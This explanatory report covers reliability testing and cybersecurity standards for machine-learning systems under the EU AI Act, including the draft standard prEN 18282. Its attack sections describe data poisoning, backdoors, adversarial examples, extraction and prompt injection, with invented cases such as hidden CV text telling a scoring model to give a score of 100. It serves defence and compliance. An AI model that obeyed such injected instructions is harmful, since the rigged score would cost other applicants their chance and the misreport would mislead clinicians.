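# Cybersecurity standards for machine learning and mandatory reliability testing of AI systems

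## What reliability testing means for machine learning, and how a standard becomes binding

Reliability testing measures how likely a system is to do its job without failing. Engineers have long tested engines, relays and ordinary software this way. Governments and standards bodies now demand similar evidence for some products that use machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They also demand evidence that these products can withstand deliberate attack. In some markets, a maker may not sell a system without this evidence.

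The maker of a program that examines chest X-rays for a collapsed lung might tell a hospital that the program is accurate, robust, reliable and secure. These are four different claims, and a test that supports one may not support the others.

### Four claims about one product

Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that are correct on a defined set of data. If a program agrees with radiologists' labels on 9,700 of 10,000 chest X-rays, its accuracy on that set is 97%. The figure depends heavily on the mix of X-rays. If one in a hundred shows a collapsed lung, a program that always answers "clear" is 99% accurate but misses every case. Testers therefore also report recall, the share of real cases that the program finds, and precision, the share of the cases it flags that are real. Raising one usually lowers the other. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and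 Cadzow, 2023), a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, states that machine learning systems cannot reach 100% on both, so a learned system will sometimes be wrong, and it is hard to know when.

Robustness is how well a system keeps its performance when inputs or conditions change, accidentally or deliberately. For example, a system that reads X-rays may receive images from a new scanner, or images taken at the bedside with the patient lying at an angle. Security researchers often use the word more narrowly, to mean resistance to attack. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the tester states which changes it covers.

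Reliability is the probability that a system does what its specification demands, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. If T is the moment of the first failure, reliability over a period t is

R(t) = P(T > t),

the probability of no failure up to time t. NIST, the US standards institute, uses an international definition with the same ingredients in its AI Risk Management Framework: required performance, no failure, a given interval, given conditions.

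A high accuracy score does not give this number. Suppose each film has the same independent chance p of being misread. The probability of n correct readings in a row is then R(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ. At 97% accuracy, p = 0.03, and the chance of reading a day's 100 films without an error is 0.97¹⁰⁰, a little under 5%. For a 99% chance of reading 6,000 films without an error, p would have to be about one in 600,000, which is far too small to measure with a test on 10,000 films.

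The assumption that errors are independent may be wrong. If a badly adjusted scanner spoils all 100 readings on 3% of days and the program makes no mistakes on the other days, accuracy is still 97%, but the chance of a faultless day rises from 5% to 97%. Determining daily reliability therefore requires data on how errors cluster, as well as the accuracy figure.

Another gap is that a test set consists of past films, while R(t) concerns future ones. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025), the general international document on the subject, defines "concept drift" as a change over time in the statistical properties of input data that makes a model perform worse. If the failure rate λ changes over time, reliability becomes R(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds), and a test before sale gives at best the initial value of λ. Someone must also decide what counts as a failure.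 A server crash that leaves the doctor with no reading surely does, but accuracy scores don't include it.

In the narrow sense that Bezombes and colleagues describe, security means protection against attacks on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its data. A broader sense also includes robustness, accuracy, human oversight and data quality. A security claim, unlike a reliability claim, has to hold when an attacker chooses the input. A program that errs on one film in a million will err every time for an attacker who can produce that film, so its average failure rate on ordinary films does not put an upper limit on the risk.

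### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

Testers of ordinary software start from a specification. For example, a payroll program must deduct tax at published rates, so a tester can calculate the correct deduction for any salary and compare it with the program's output. To save effort, testers sort inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and try a few from each group, a technique called equivalence partitioning.

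The X-ray program has no complete specification because nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a collapsed lung looks like. The maker trained a model on examples instead. Even if the code that runs the model has no faults, the model can give wrong results because of its data. NIST's *Measure*, part of the playbook that accompanies the institute's framework, lists new failure modes and an inherent dependence on training data as ways AI differs from traditional software. Bezombes and colleagues point out that training sets can be too large for anyone to check by hand for missing groups of people, wrong labels or deliberate tampering.

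The correct output may be unknown as well. Testers score a model against labels, which the field calls "ground truth", but ISO/IEC notes in its definition that the term does not imply that the labels always match the real world. If the radiologist who labelled a film missed the collapse, a program that also misses it is scored as correct.

Equivalence partitioning is hard to apply to machine learning because similar inputs can produce different outputs. A change to a few pixels, invisible to a doctor, can reverse the answer. Some systems also give different outputs to the same input on different runs. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that a laboratory can suppress this variation by fixing the random seeds, hardware and software versions, but that the results often don't match live use, where loads shift and models are updated. They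 propose to call a test reproducible if the measured properties stay stable under controlled variation. The laboratory would take a baseline with everything fixed, vary the conditions in ways that resemble real use, and report the variance and confidence intervals. This is a workable way to measure variation, but someone still has to decide how much is tolerable.

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, published in November 2025, applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of software testing standards to AI systems. It keeps the ordinary test process and adds to it. Testers first list what could go wrong, then estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, rank the risks and choose tests to treat them. The standard adds two stages that ordinary software testing lacks, between the testing of single code modules and the testing of how components fit together. Data quality testing checks the data behind the model,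 for instance whether the films represent the patients the hospital will see. Model testing then checks whether the model performs acceptably in its intended use. Each model in a system goes through both stages.

The organisation that does the testing decides much of what is tested, because it chooses tests based on its own list of risks. Under the document, it may also decide that the best way to treat a risk is to accept it, transfer it to somebody else or prepare a contingency plan instead of testing. Two makers could therefore follow the same process and produce very different evidence.

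### Attacks on the model and its data

An intruder who steals a hospital password attacks ordinary software, and ordinary security measures apply. An AI-specific attack targets the model, its data or its inputs. NIST's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) catalogues many variants, most of which fall into four classes.

- Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In the backdoor variety the model works normally until a chosen mark appears in the input, so a routine accuracy test can miss it.
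- An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model gives a wrong output. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered stop signs that image classifiers took for speed limit signs.
- Extraction attacks draw information out of a system. By studying its answers, an attacker may work out whether a certain patient's film was in the training data, reconstruct some of that data, or copy the model.
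- Prompt injection applies to language models, and consists of instructions placed in the input to make the model act against its intended use. The attacker can type them directly or hide them in a document. If the hospital also uses a language model to draft reports, a referral letter could contain concealed text telling it to report no abnormality.

Who can catch an attack depends partly on when it happens. Poisoning happens before the finished product reaches a tester, perhaps at a data supplier the maker has never audited. Prompt injection happens while the product is in use, and attackers can come up with new phrasings after the test is over.

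### The parts of a test requirement

A rule that an AI system "must be robust" doesn't specify a test that the system's maker can run. A usable test requirement has seven parts, listed below with an invented example for the X-ray program.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Which products fall under the rule | Software that flags disease on medical images |
| Property tested | Accuracy, robustness, reliability or security | Accuracy at hospitals that supplied no training data |
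| Method | The data, procedure and measure | Recall and precision on 5,000 newly labelled films |
| Threat model | What an attacker knows, wants and can do | An outsider who can alter a film in transit but cannot inspect the model |
| Tester | Who runs the test | An outside laboratory |
| Acceptance criterion | The result that counts as a pass | Recall of at least 95% in every age group |
| Trigger for retesting | The event after which the old result no longer suffices | Retraining, or a new type of scanner |

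The threat model matters only where the rule concerns attacks, but there it largely determines whether a program passes. A program may resist an outsider who can only submit films, yet fail immediately against an insider who has a copy of the model. The choice of tester is part of conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body shows that a product meets the legal requirements.

Acceptance criteria are the hardest part to write into a general standard. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a standard for all AI systems cannot set thresholds that make sense in every sector, since a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in diagnosis. They propose that general standards define families of tests and that sector profiles set the numbers, so a clinical profile could require a minimum recall and a rail profile could use a different criterion. Vassilev and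 colleagues likewise decline to recommend how much risk from attack is acceptable, because it depends on the use. This division is sensible, but until a sector body writes its profile, a system's maker can run the tests but has no threshold for passing them.

Makers update models often, and a full evaluation after each update can be too expensive. Bisconti and Galisai suggest setting a rule in advance for deciding what a maker can monitor continuously, what needs periodic tests, and what needs a formal reassessment.

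### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

Standards from bodies such as ISO are voluntary, though their wording can sound mandatory. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Under ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, testers of AI systems "shall" follow the process in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2 and "should" identify and document the stakeholders. The same document calls periodic repetition of model tests in production "essential", but that sentence creates no requirement because it contains no "shall". Even a "shall" binds only those who choose to follow the standard or are obliged to by something outside it.

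A law can make a standard binding by naming it and requiring makers to meet it. The standard then has the force of law, and any departure from it is a breach.

European product law usually takes a softer route. Since 1985, under what the EU calls the New Approach, laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards, according to a document published by the European Ombudsman. The European Commission asks one or more of the three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write a standard in support of a law. Experts draft it, national standards bodies vote on it, and an annex maps its clauses to the legal provisions they support. The Commission then reviews the text. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect. Publication by the standards body alone does not give it legal effect.

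A product that meets the harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, which means it counts as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the burden of proof shifts to the public authorities, who would have to disprove conformity. A maker may show compliance by other means, but must then defend its own method point by point, which creates a strong incentive to follow the standard. The presumption does not automatically extend to international standards. The Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, did not match the aims of the EU's AI Act, and requested a new one.

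That new standard, EN 18286:2026, creates only a narrow presumption. It was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and its citation took effect on 14 October. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, and the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the presumption applies to Article 17 of the Act, which deals with that subject. The maker of the X-ray program could follow EN 18286 fully and still gain no presumption that the program is accurate, robust or secure, because those properties fall under Article 15. The Commission has requested separate standards for them.

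A regulator can also make a standard binding by requiring a licence or a filing. The maker must submit test results before the product goes on sale or the service opens, and the regulator refuses an incomplete or failing file. The standard may remain formally voluntary, but makers who don't follow it must show equivalent evidence to enter the market.

Finally, a buyer can write a standard into a purchase contract. The hospital might require tests under ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, set a minimum recall, and withhold payment until the program reaches it. Only that hospital can enforce these terms, so another hospital buying the same program would need its own clause.

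## What the EU AI Act requires to be tested, and for which systems

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is a 2024 regulation that sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, imposes disclosure duties on some others and leaves most systems alone. Its strictest product requirements, including a duty to test, apply to high-risk AI systems. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company or public body that develops a system (or has it developed) and markets it under its own name. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have lighter duties.

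Suppose a provider wants to sell EU employers a program that reads job applications, scores the applicants and shows a recruiter the highest scorers.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity under Article 15

The first of Article 15's five paragraphs (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's life. It contains no figures and doesn't mention reliability as a probability. The requirement for consistent performance comes closest, but it specifies no period or number of uses, so a tester cannot turn it into a reliability target.

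The second paragraph requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology (measurement science) authorities. It sets no deadline and does not oblige providers to use the results.

Under the third paragraph, the provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also cover robustness and cybersecurity, state the levels against which the provider tested the system, and describe foreseeable circumstances that could change those levels. The provider of the recruitment program might report that it finds 95% of suitable applicants, and warn that the figure falls for applications translated from another language. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people.

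The fourth paragraph requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings, and especially when it interacts with people or other systems. Permitted solutions include backups and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after sale, its outputs can influence its later inputs, and the provider must eliminate or reduce the risk of such feedback loops as far as possible. Suppose the recruitment program retrains on the job performance of the people employers hired. It gets no data on how rejected applicants would have performed, so an early bias against career changers could persist or grow.

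The fifth paragraph requires a system to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components (which the Act calls model poisoning), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. Under Recital 76, part of the Act's explanatory preamble (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), providers should also take account of the underlying computer infrastructure as appropriate.

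The list of attacks does not include prompt injection. For example, a job applicant could hide white text in a CV with instructions for a language model to give it the highest score. The general duty probably covers this, since the applicant is an outsider altering an output and the list is not exhaustive. But a provider that tested only for the listed attacks would miss one of the easiest attacks on its product.

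### Thresholds set before the test

The duty to test comes from Article 9, while Article 15 describes the result the system must achieve. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system, identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and then taking measures to reduce them. Tests help the provider choose those measures, and must also ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements, including those of Article 15.

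The provider must finish testing before it sells the system or puts it into service, and should also test during development as appropriate. It may test under real-world conditions. Each test must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose.

A probabilistic threshold accounts for chance variation in the test sample. The provider of the recruitment program might choose as its metric the share of suitable applicants whom the program wrongly rejects, and set a threshold of below 5% with 95% confidence. If the program rejects 35 of 1,000 suitable applicants, the observed rate is 3.5% and the upper confidence limit is about 4.6%, so the program passes. If it rejects 4 of 100, the observed rate of 4% is still below 5%, but the upper limit is about 9%, so the program fails. Setting the threshold before testing stops the provider from choosing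 one to fit the result.

The provider still chooses the metric, the target value and the confidence level. Article 10 requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who judges it. In practice the provider judges first, and an outside assessor or public authority may disagree later.

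A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects compliance, or any change to the purpose for which the system was assessed. Monthly retraining therefore does not have to trigger a reassessment if the provider described it in advance. The provider must also set out in its quality management system which tests it runs before, during and after development, and how often.

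### Does "appropriate" set a level?

Critics point out that providers cannot look up the required level of accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity anywhere. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an engineering guide to the Act, objects that the Act does not clearly define these three terms, which make up the title of Article 15. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, shows the practical effect by separating yes/no checks from questions that need judgement in context. The yes/no checks cover whether the provider has documented error rates, completed robustness reports and run security tests, so a provider could pass them all with a poor system. An assessor needs judgement to decide whether the accuracy threshold suits the use, whether the robustness tests cover all relevant scenarios and whether the protections are strong enough.

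Defenders of the wording reply that the appropriate level has to depend on the use, as Bisconti and Galisai argued about general standards. The law firm Lewis Silkin finds some proportionality in the cybersecurity paragraph, since the solutions must match the risks and circumstances. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* accepts the open wording and tries to make it usable by proposing conceptual tests for what counts as appropriate and state-of-the-art mitigation, and criteria for scaling robustness and cybersecurity controls to the risk.

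No single threshold would work for all systems, but that doesn't justify leaving the choice to the provider, who gains from a low one. The Act has some checks on that choice. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so a program that misses twice as many suitable applicants as its competitors would be hard to defend. Buyers can also compare products' declared accuracy figures, at least when providers use the same metric. These checks work better for accuracy than for resistance to attack, where competitors' products may all be weak and few buyers can verify a declared level. Until sector bodies or regulators publish thresholds for particular uses, the requirement for an "appropriate" level obliges providers to justify the level they choose but sets no fixed minimum.

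### Which systems are high-risk

A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it must be a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Under Article 6(2), the provider must intend it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

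The AI Act treats products differently depending on which section of Annex I lists them. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that for products in Section A, such as toys, radio equipment and medical devices, all the high-risk requirements apply directly. For products in Section B, such as motor vehicles, aircraft and railways, the Act mostly leaves it to legislators to write similar requirements into each sector's own laws, so a car maker does not have to meet Article 15 directly.

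Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose use is on the Annex III list. A provider can claim the exemption if the system poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment;
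- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. A provider that claims it must document its reasoning before sale and register the system.

Article 43 determines who performs the conformity assessment. For products in Section A, the outside assessment that the product law already requires must also cover the AI requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own system. The provider of a biometric system may do so only if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications, which are the Commission's substitute for such standards. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated.

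| System | Assessor | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Annex I, Section A products | The outside body that assesses the product | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in Annex I, Section B products | Depends on the sector's own law | Article 15 does not apply directly |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
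| Other uses in Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |

No harmonised standard yet covers Article 15. This affects who does the testing as well as how it is done, because without a standard, all biometric providers would need a notified body if they had to comply today.

The recruitment program is not a product under any law in Annex I, so the first route does not apply. The second does, because Annex III lists software that filters job applications and evaluates candidates. The provider cannot claim the exemption for preparatory work, because the program profiles people by processing their personal data to predict how they will perform at work. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification base high-risk status on a system's intended purpose, regardless of human involvement, so the recruiter's final say does not change the result. The program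 is therefore high-risk, and its provider must test it but may assess it without an outside body.

A program that only converts CVs into a common layout would probably not count as high-risk, because it performs a narrow procedural task. Splitting the scoring program into small, harmless-looking modules would not avoid the high-risk classification, because the draft guidelines treat systems that jointly influence a decision as one system.

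### The 2026 changes to dates and scope

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the Act's high-risk duties shortly before the first of them were due to start. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for Annex III uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations*, the legislators' main reasons were delays in preparing standards and other guidance and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

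The new dates also affect older systems. If a high-risk system was already in service before the relevant date, the rules apply to its operator only if the design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities are treated separately. A provider that sells the recruitment program in November 2027 and does not change its design may therefore never have to make it meet Article 15.

The Omnibus also narrowed the product route. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as user assistance, convenience, performance optimisation or quality control, no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. The route also excludes products that need outside assessment only because of radio interference that does not affect health or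 safety.

A group of member states led by Germany wanted to move all Section A products into Section B, which would have exempted them from the AI Act's direct requirements. The compromise moved only machinery, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* calls a narrow carve-out. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt rules specifying where it will limit the Act's requirements for Section A products because product law already gives equivalent or better protection, and some providers will not know their exact duties until then.

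### General-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks, and other companies build products on it. The Act regulates the model separately from those products. If a recruitment program runs on another company's language model, the program's provider must comply with Article 15, and the model's developer has separate duties.

The heaviest of these apply to models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. For many language models, developers can estimate the number as

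C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would use about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations and just exceed the threshold. The threshold measures effort put into training and says nothing directly about behaviour, so a provider may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission may designate a smaller model that it considers equally capable.

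Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art protocols, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. This security duty differs from Article 15's, since protecting a model's parameters from theft is no evidence that the model can withstand misleading inputs.

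The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a framework for managing systemic risk, evaluates its model and decides whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead. The signatory sets the acceptance criterion itself, as providers of high-risk systems do, by defining measurable risk tiers. The Code requires it to justify that choice in writing and, in many cases, to bring in independent evaluators. It must also state which attackers its security measures should stop, which amounts to a threat model.

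The Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for the results. It names four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this commitment.

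Signing the Code does not create a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, notes that only harmonised standards can create one and that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine breaches until 2 August 2026. It is still building its own ability to check the tests. In its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, it promises to strengthen Europe's capacity to evaluate models before they reach the EU market. The Brussels Times reports that a dedicated call will set up this capacity for cybersecurity evaluations, and that the Commission expects it to operate in 2027. This capacity would support the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these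 models, by strengthening outside assessment.

### Meeting the cybersecurity requirement through another law

Providers of high-risk systems may be able to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software products that applies from the end of 2027. Under Article 12 of that law, a high-risk AI system that it also covers counts as meeting those requirements if the product and the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements. The EU declaration of conformity, the manufacturer's formal statement of compliance, must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

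Under the third condition, a manufacturer that has secured its passwords, updates and network connections must still show protection against attacks such as data poisoning, if these are relevant to the product. The arrangement does not cover accuracy or robustness, so the provider must prove them separately.

When a product falls under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act's conformity assessment usually applies. The exception is for some products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical. If the AI Act would let the provider assess its own product but the Cyber Resilience Act requires a stricter assessment, the Cyber Resilience Act's procedure governs the cybersecurity part. A provider therefore cannot use the AI Act to avoid an outside security check.

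Not every high-risk system can use this route. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and motor vehicles, which have their own rules. The recruitment program could qualify as installed software, but probably not as a stand-alone website. Standards for the Act are also at an early stage. The first, on general security principles, appeared on 18 November 2026. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* mentions over 30 more in preparation.

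### The missing standards

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. Only EN 18286, the quality management standard, has since become a harmonised standard.

It is unclear how the planned standards will cover accuracy and robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute, titles draft prEN 18229-2 "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract there describes a standard on transparency. The Luxembourg list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) also calls Part 2 "Transparency". DIN records that work on a separate Part 4, on accuracy alone, began on 4 August 2026. Most likely, the committee rearranged the series and DIN kept an old title. If so, accuracy has moved to Part 4, but the Luxembourg list of major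 drafts from July shows no separate part for robustness.

Part 4 probably won't contain pass marks for particular uses, because StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as providing terminology, requirements and guidance that aren't specific to any sector. A separate draft, prEN 18282, covers cybersecurity.

Time is also short, because work on Part 4 began only 16 months before the Annex III duties start. European standards take six years on average, according to *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, a Romanian news report from Gândul. It covers a Commission proposal to cut the average to four years and make harmonised standards free to read.

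In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to make the standards available by the end of 2026. Their technical boards asked for a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the public enquiry, the stage at which national members and others comment, has a positive outcome. Comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version, so an error found at that stage could remain in the published standard until it is revised. The draft of prEN 18229-2 carries the date January 2027, so that part will miss the 2026 target.

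The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, that its checklist for reviewing finished standards calls for reproducible tests and wording clear enough to prevent arbitrary choices. It had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. If the finished standards fall short, the Commission will reconsider writing common specifications, and it may issue guidance in the meantime.

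The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group argued that large technology companies dominate the drafting committee, and that the public should be able to see the experts' affiliations and the working papers. The European Commission (2025) had already told the group in January 2025 that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. However, the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law and expects the Commission to monitor their development closely.

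In its later reply, the Commission accepted the duty to monitor and said that seven officials observe the committee's work. It still opposed disclosure, arguing that a draft has no legal effect before citation and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also cited a committee questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This does not settle the complaint, because the Commission said that it has no official statistics and that the committee's member list omits professional affiliations.

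The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the reply from the European Commission (2026). But she asked the Commission to secure more transparency from the standards bodies, a request published two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission had responded to concerns about access by saying that outsiders can comment on drafts during the public enquiry. If a standard skips the formal vote, those comments will come too late to change the version that first takes legal effect.

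## The draft European cybersecurity standard for high-risk AI

The draft standard prEN 18282 is meant to describe how providers of high-risk AI systems can meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. If the European Commission cites the finished version in the Official Journal, systems that follow it will be presumed to conform to the requirements it covers. The joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC sent the draft to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026.

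The free sample of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and many of the definitions, but not the procedure, which fills clauses 5 to 12. The full text is sold, and the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), costs from €149.80. Anyone can therefore read the order of the steps, the classes of attack and the types of test for free, but the wording of the requirements, including those on testing in clause 11, is only in the paid text.

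### What the draft covers and leaves out

The draft applies to high-risk AI systems, but providers of other systems can use it too. It covers only AI-specific attacks. Ordinary IT security, such as protecting passwords, servers and networks, is still necessary but out of scope. For the recruitment program that scores job applications, the draft covers an applicant who manipulates the score through the text of a CV, but not an intruder who logs in with an administrator's stolen password and edits the scores.

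The Commission's request was broader than prEN 18282 because it also covered attacks through the ICT infrastructure underneath an AI system, according to *Cybersecurity for AI Systems*, a page from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that tracks standards. A provider that follows prEN 18282 will need other standards to address those attacks. Annex B of the draft recommends, but does not require, organisational controls, including good software engineering practice and an information security management system that takes AI into account.

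The draft's definition of AI cybersecurity mentions "malicious third parties", but it is unclear whether this includes insiders. An employee of the provider who deliberately mislabels training data would not normally be called a third party, yet can poison the data more easily than most outsiders. The draft's definition of data poisoning does not limit who the attacker can be, so a cautious provider would count its own staff as potential attackers.

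Other drafts cover accuracy and robustness against accidental changes. StandICT.eu's *Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug*, a profile of the expert who leads the cybersecurity working group, lists a Part 4 of prEN 18229 on accuracy and a Part 5 on robustness. Robustness therefore seems to have its own planned part, although the Luxembourg list of major drafts omits it.

### The procedure, step by step

Clause 5 sets up an overall framework, and clauses 6 to 12 follow the order in which a provider would do the work. The recruitment program can illustrate the steps, using invented details. It runs as a web service. A language model reads each CV, scores it from 0 to 100, and shows the recruiter the twenty highest scorers. Every three months, the provider retrains the model on recruiters' decisions.

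**Circumstances and assets (clause 6).** The provider describes the system's operational context, the assets that matter for cybersecurity and the conditions of use. In the draft, a system's "environment" means long-term structural factors, while its "circumstances" are short-term conditions that shape the risk in a particular situation. The program's environment includes an upload page open to the public. Its circumstances might include a week in which 3,000 people apply for one job and the recruiter reads only the top twenty CVs. Its assets include the scoring instructions that the provider places in front of each CV. Annex D covers AI-specific assets and is normative, meaning it forms part of the requirements.

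**Vulnerabilities (clause 7).** The language model receives the scoring instructions and the CV as one continuous text, so it cannot reliably tell which instructions come from the provider and which from the applicant.

**Threats (clause 8).** An applicant could hide an instruction in white text in a CV, directing the model to give it a score of 100. The draft calls this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from direct prompt injection, in which the attacker prompts the system themselves.

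**Risks (clause 9).** The draft defines cybersecurity risk as a combination of the size of a loss or disruption and the probability of the incident that causes it. The provider may express that probability as a number or in words. For example, a provider might rate hidden text as "likely" because applicants can easily add it, and rate the consequences as serious because a better-qualified person could lose an interview.

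One note to the definition could lead a provider to underestimate this risk, because it describes threats that "cause harm to an organization", an idea taken from a general information security standard. Here the people harmed are rejected applicants, who belong to neither the provider nor the employer. But the introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the draft includes the AI Act's broader definition of risk, so the provider should count the applicants' losses as well. The results of applying the draft feed into the risk management system that Article 9 of the Act already requires, rather than a separate one.

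**Measures (clause 10).** The provider chooses and implements measures against each relevant threat. To counter the hidden text, it converts every CV into an image and extracts the text from that image, so text that a person can't see never reaches the model.

The provider tests whether the measures work (clause 11) and then documents the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests (clause 12). Clause 12 also covers the instructions for use, in which Article 13 of the Act requires the provider to inform deployers about cybersecurity.

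### Five classes of attack, five kinds of measure

Clause 10 is the longest of these clauses, at about twelve pages. Article 15 lists five problems and calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control" them. The draft has 25 subclauses, one for each combination of problem and type of measure. The table lists the five problems and simplifies the draft's definitions.

| Class | What it means in the draft | Invented example |
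|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating training data, or data that the system uses or retrieves in operation | A staffing agency with an employer's account rates all its own candidates as excellent, so that retraining favours them |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating the model's parameters, design or training process, or a pre-trained component | A language model that the provider downloaded gives top scores to any CV with a certain phrase |
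| Evasion | Changing the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs | An applicant replaces a few words with rare synonyms that raise the score |
| Confidentiality attack | Extracting or reconstructing protected information, such as training data, parameters or built-in instructions | A rival submits hundreds of CVs and works out the scoring rules |
| Model flaw | A weakness in the model's design, settings or implementation that an attacker can exploit | The model favours long CVs, so applicants add padding |

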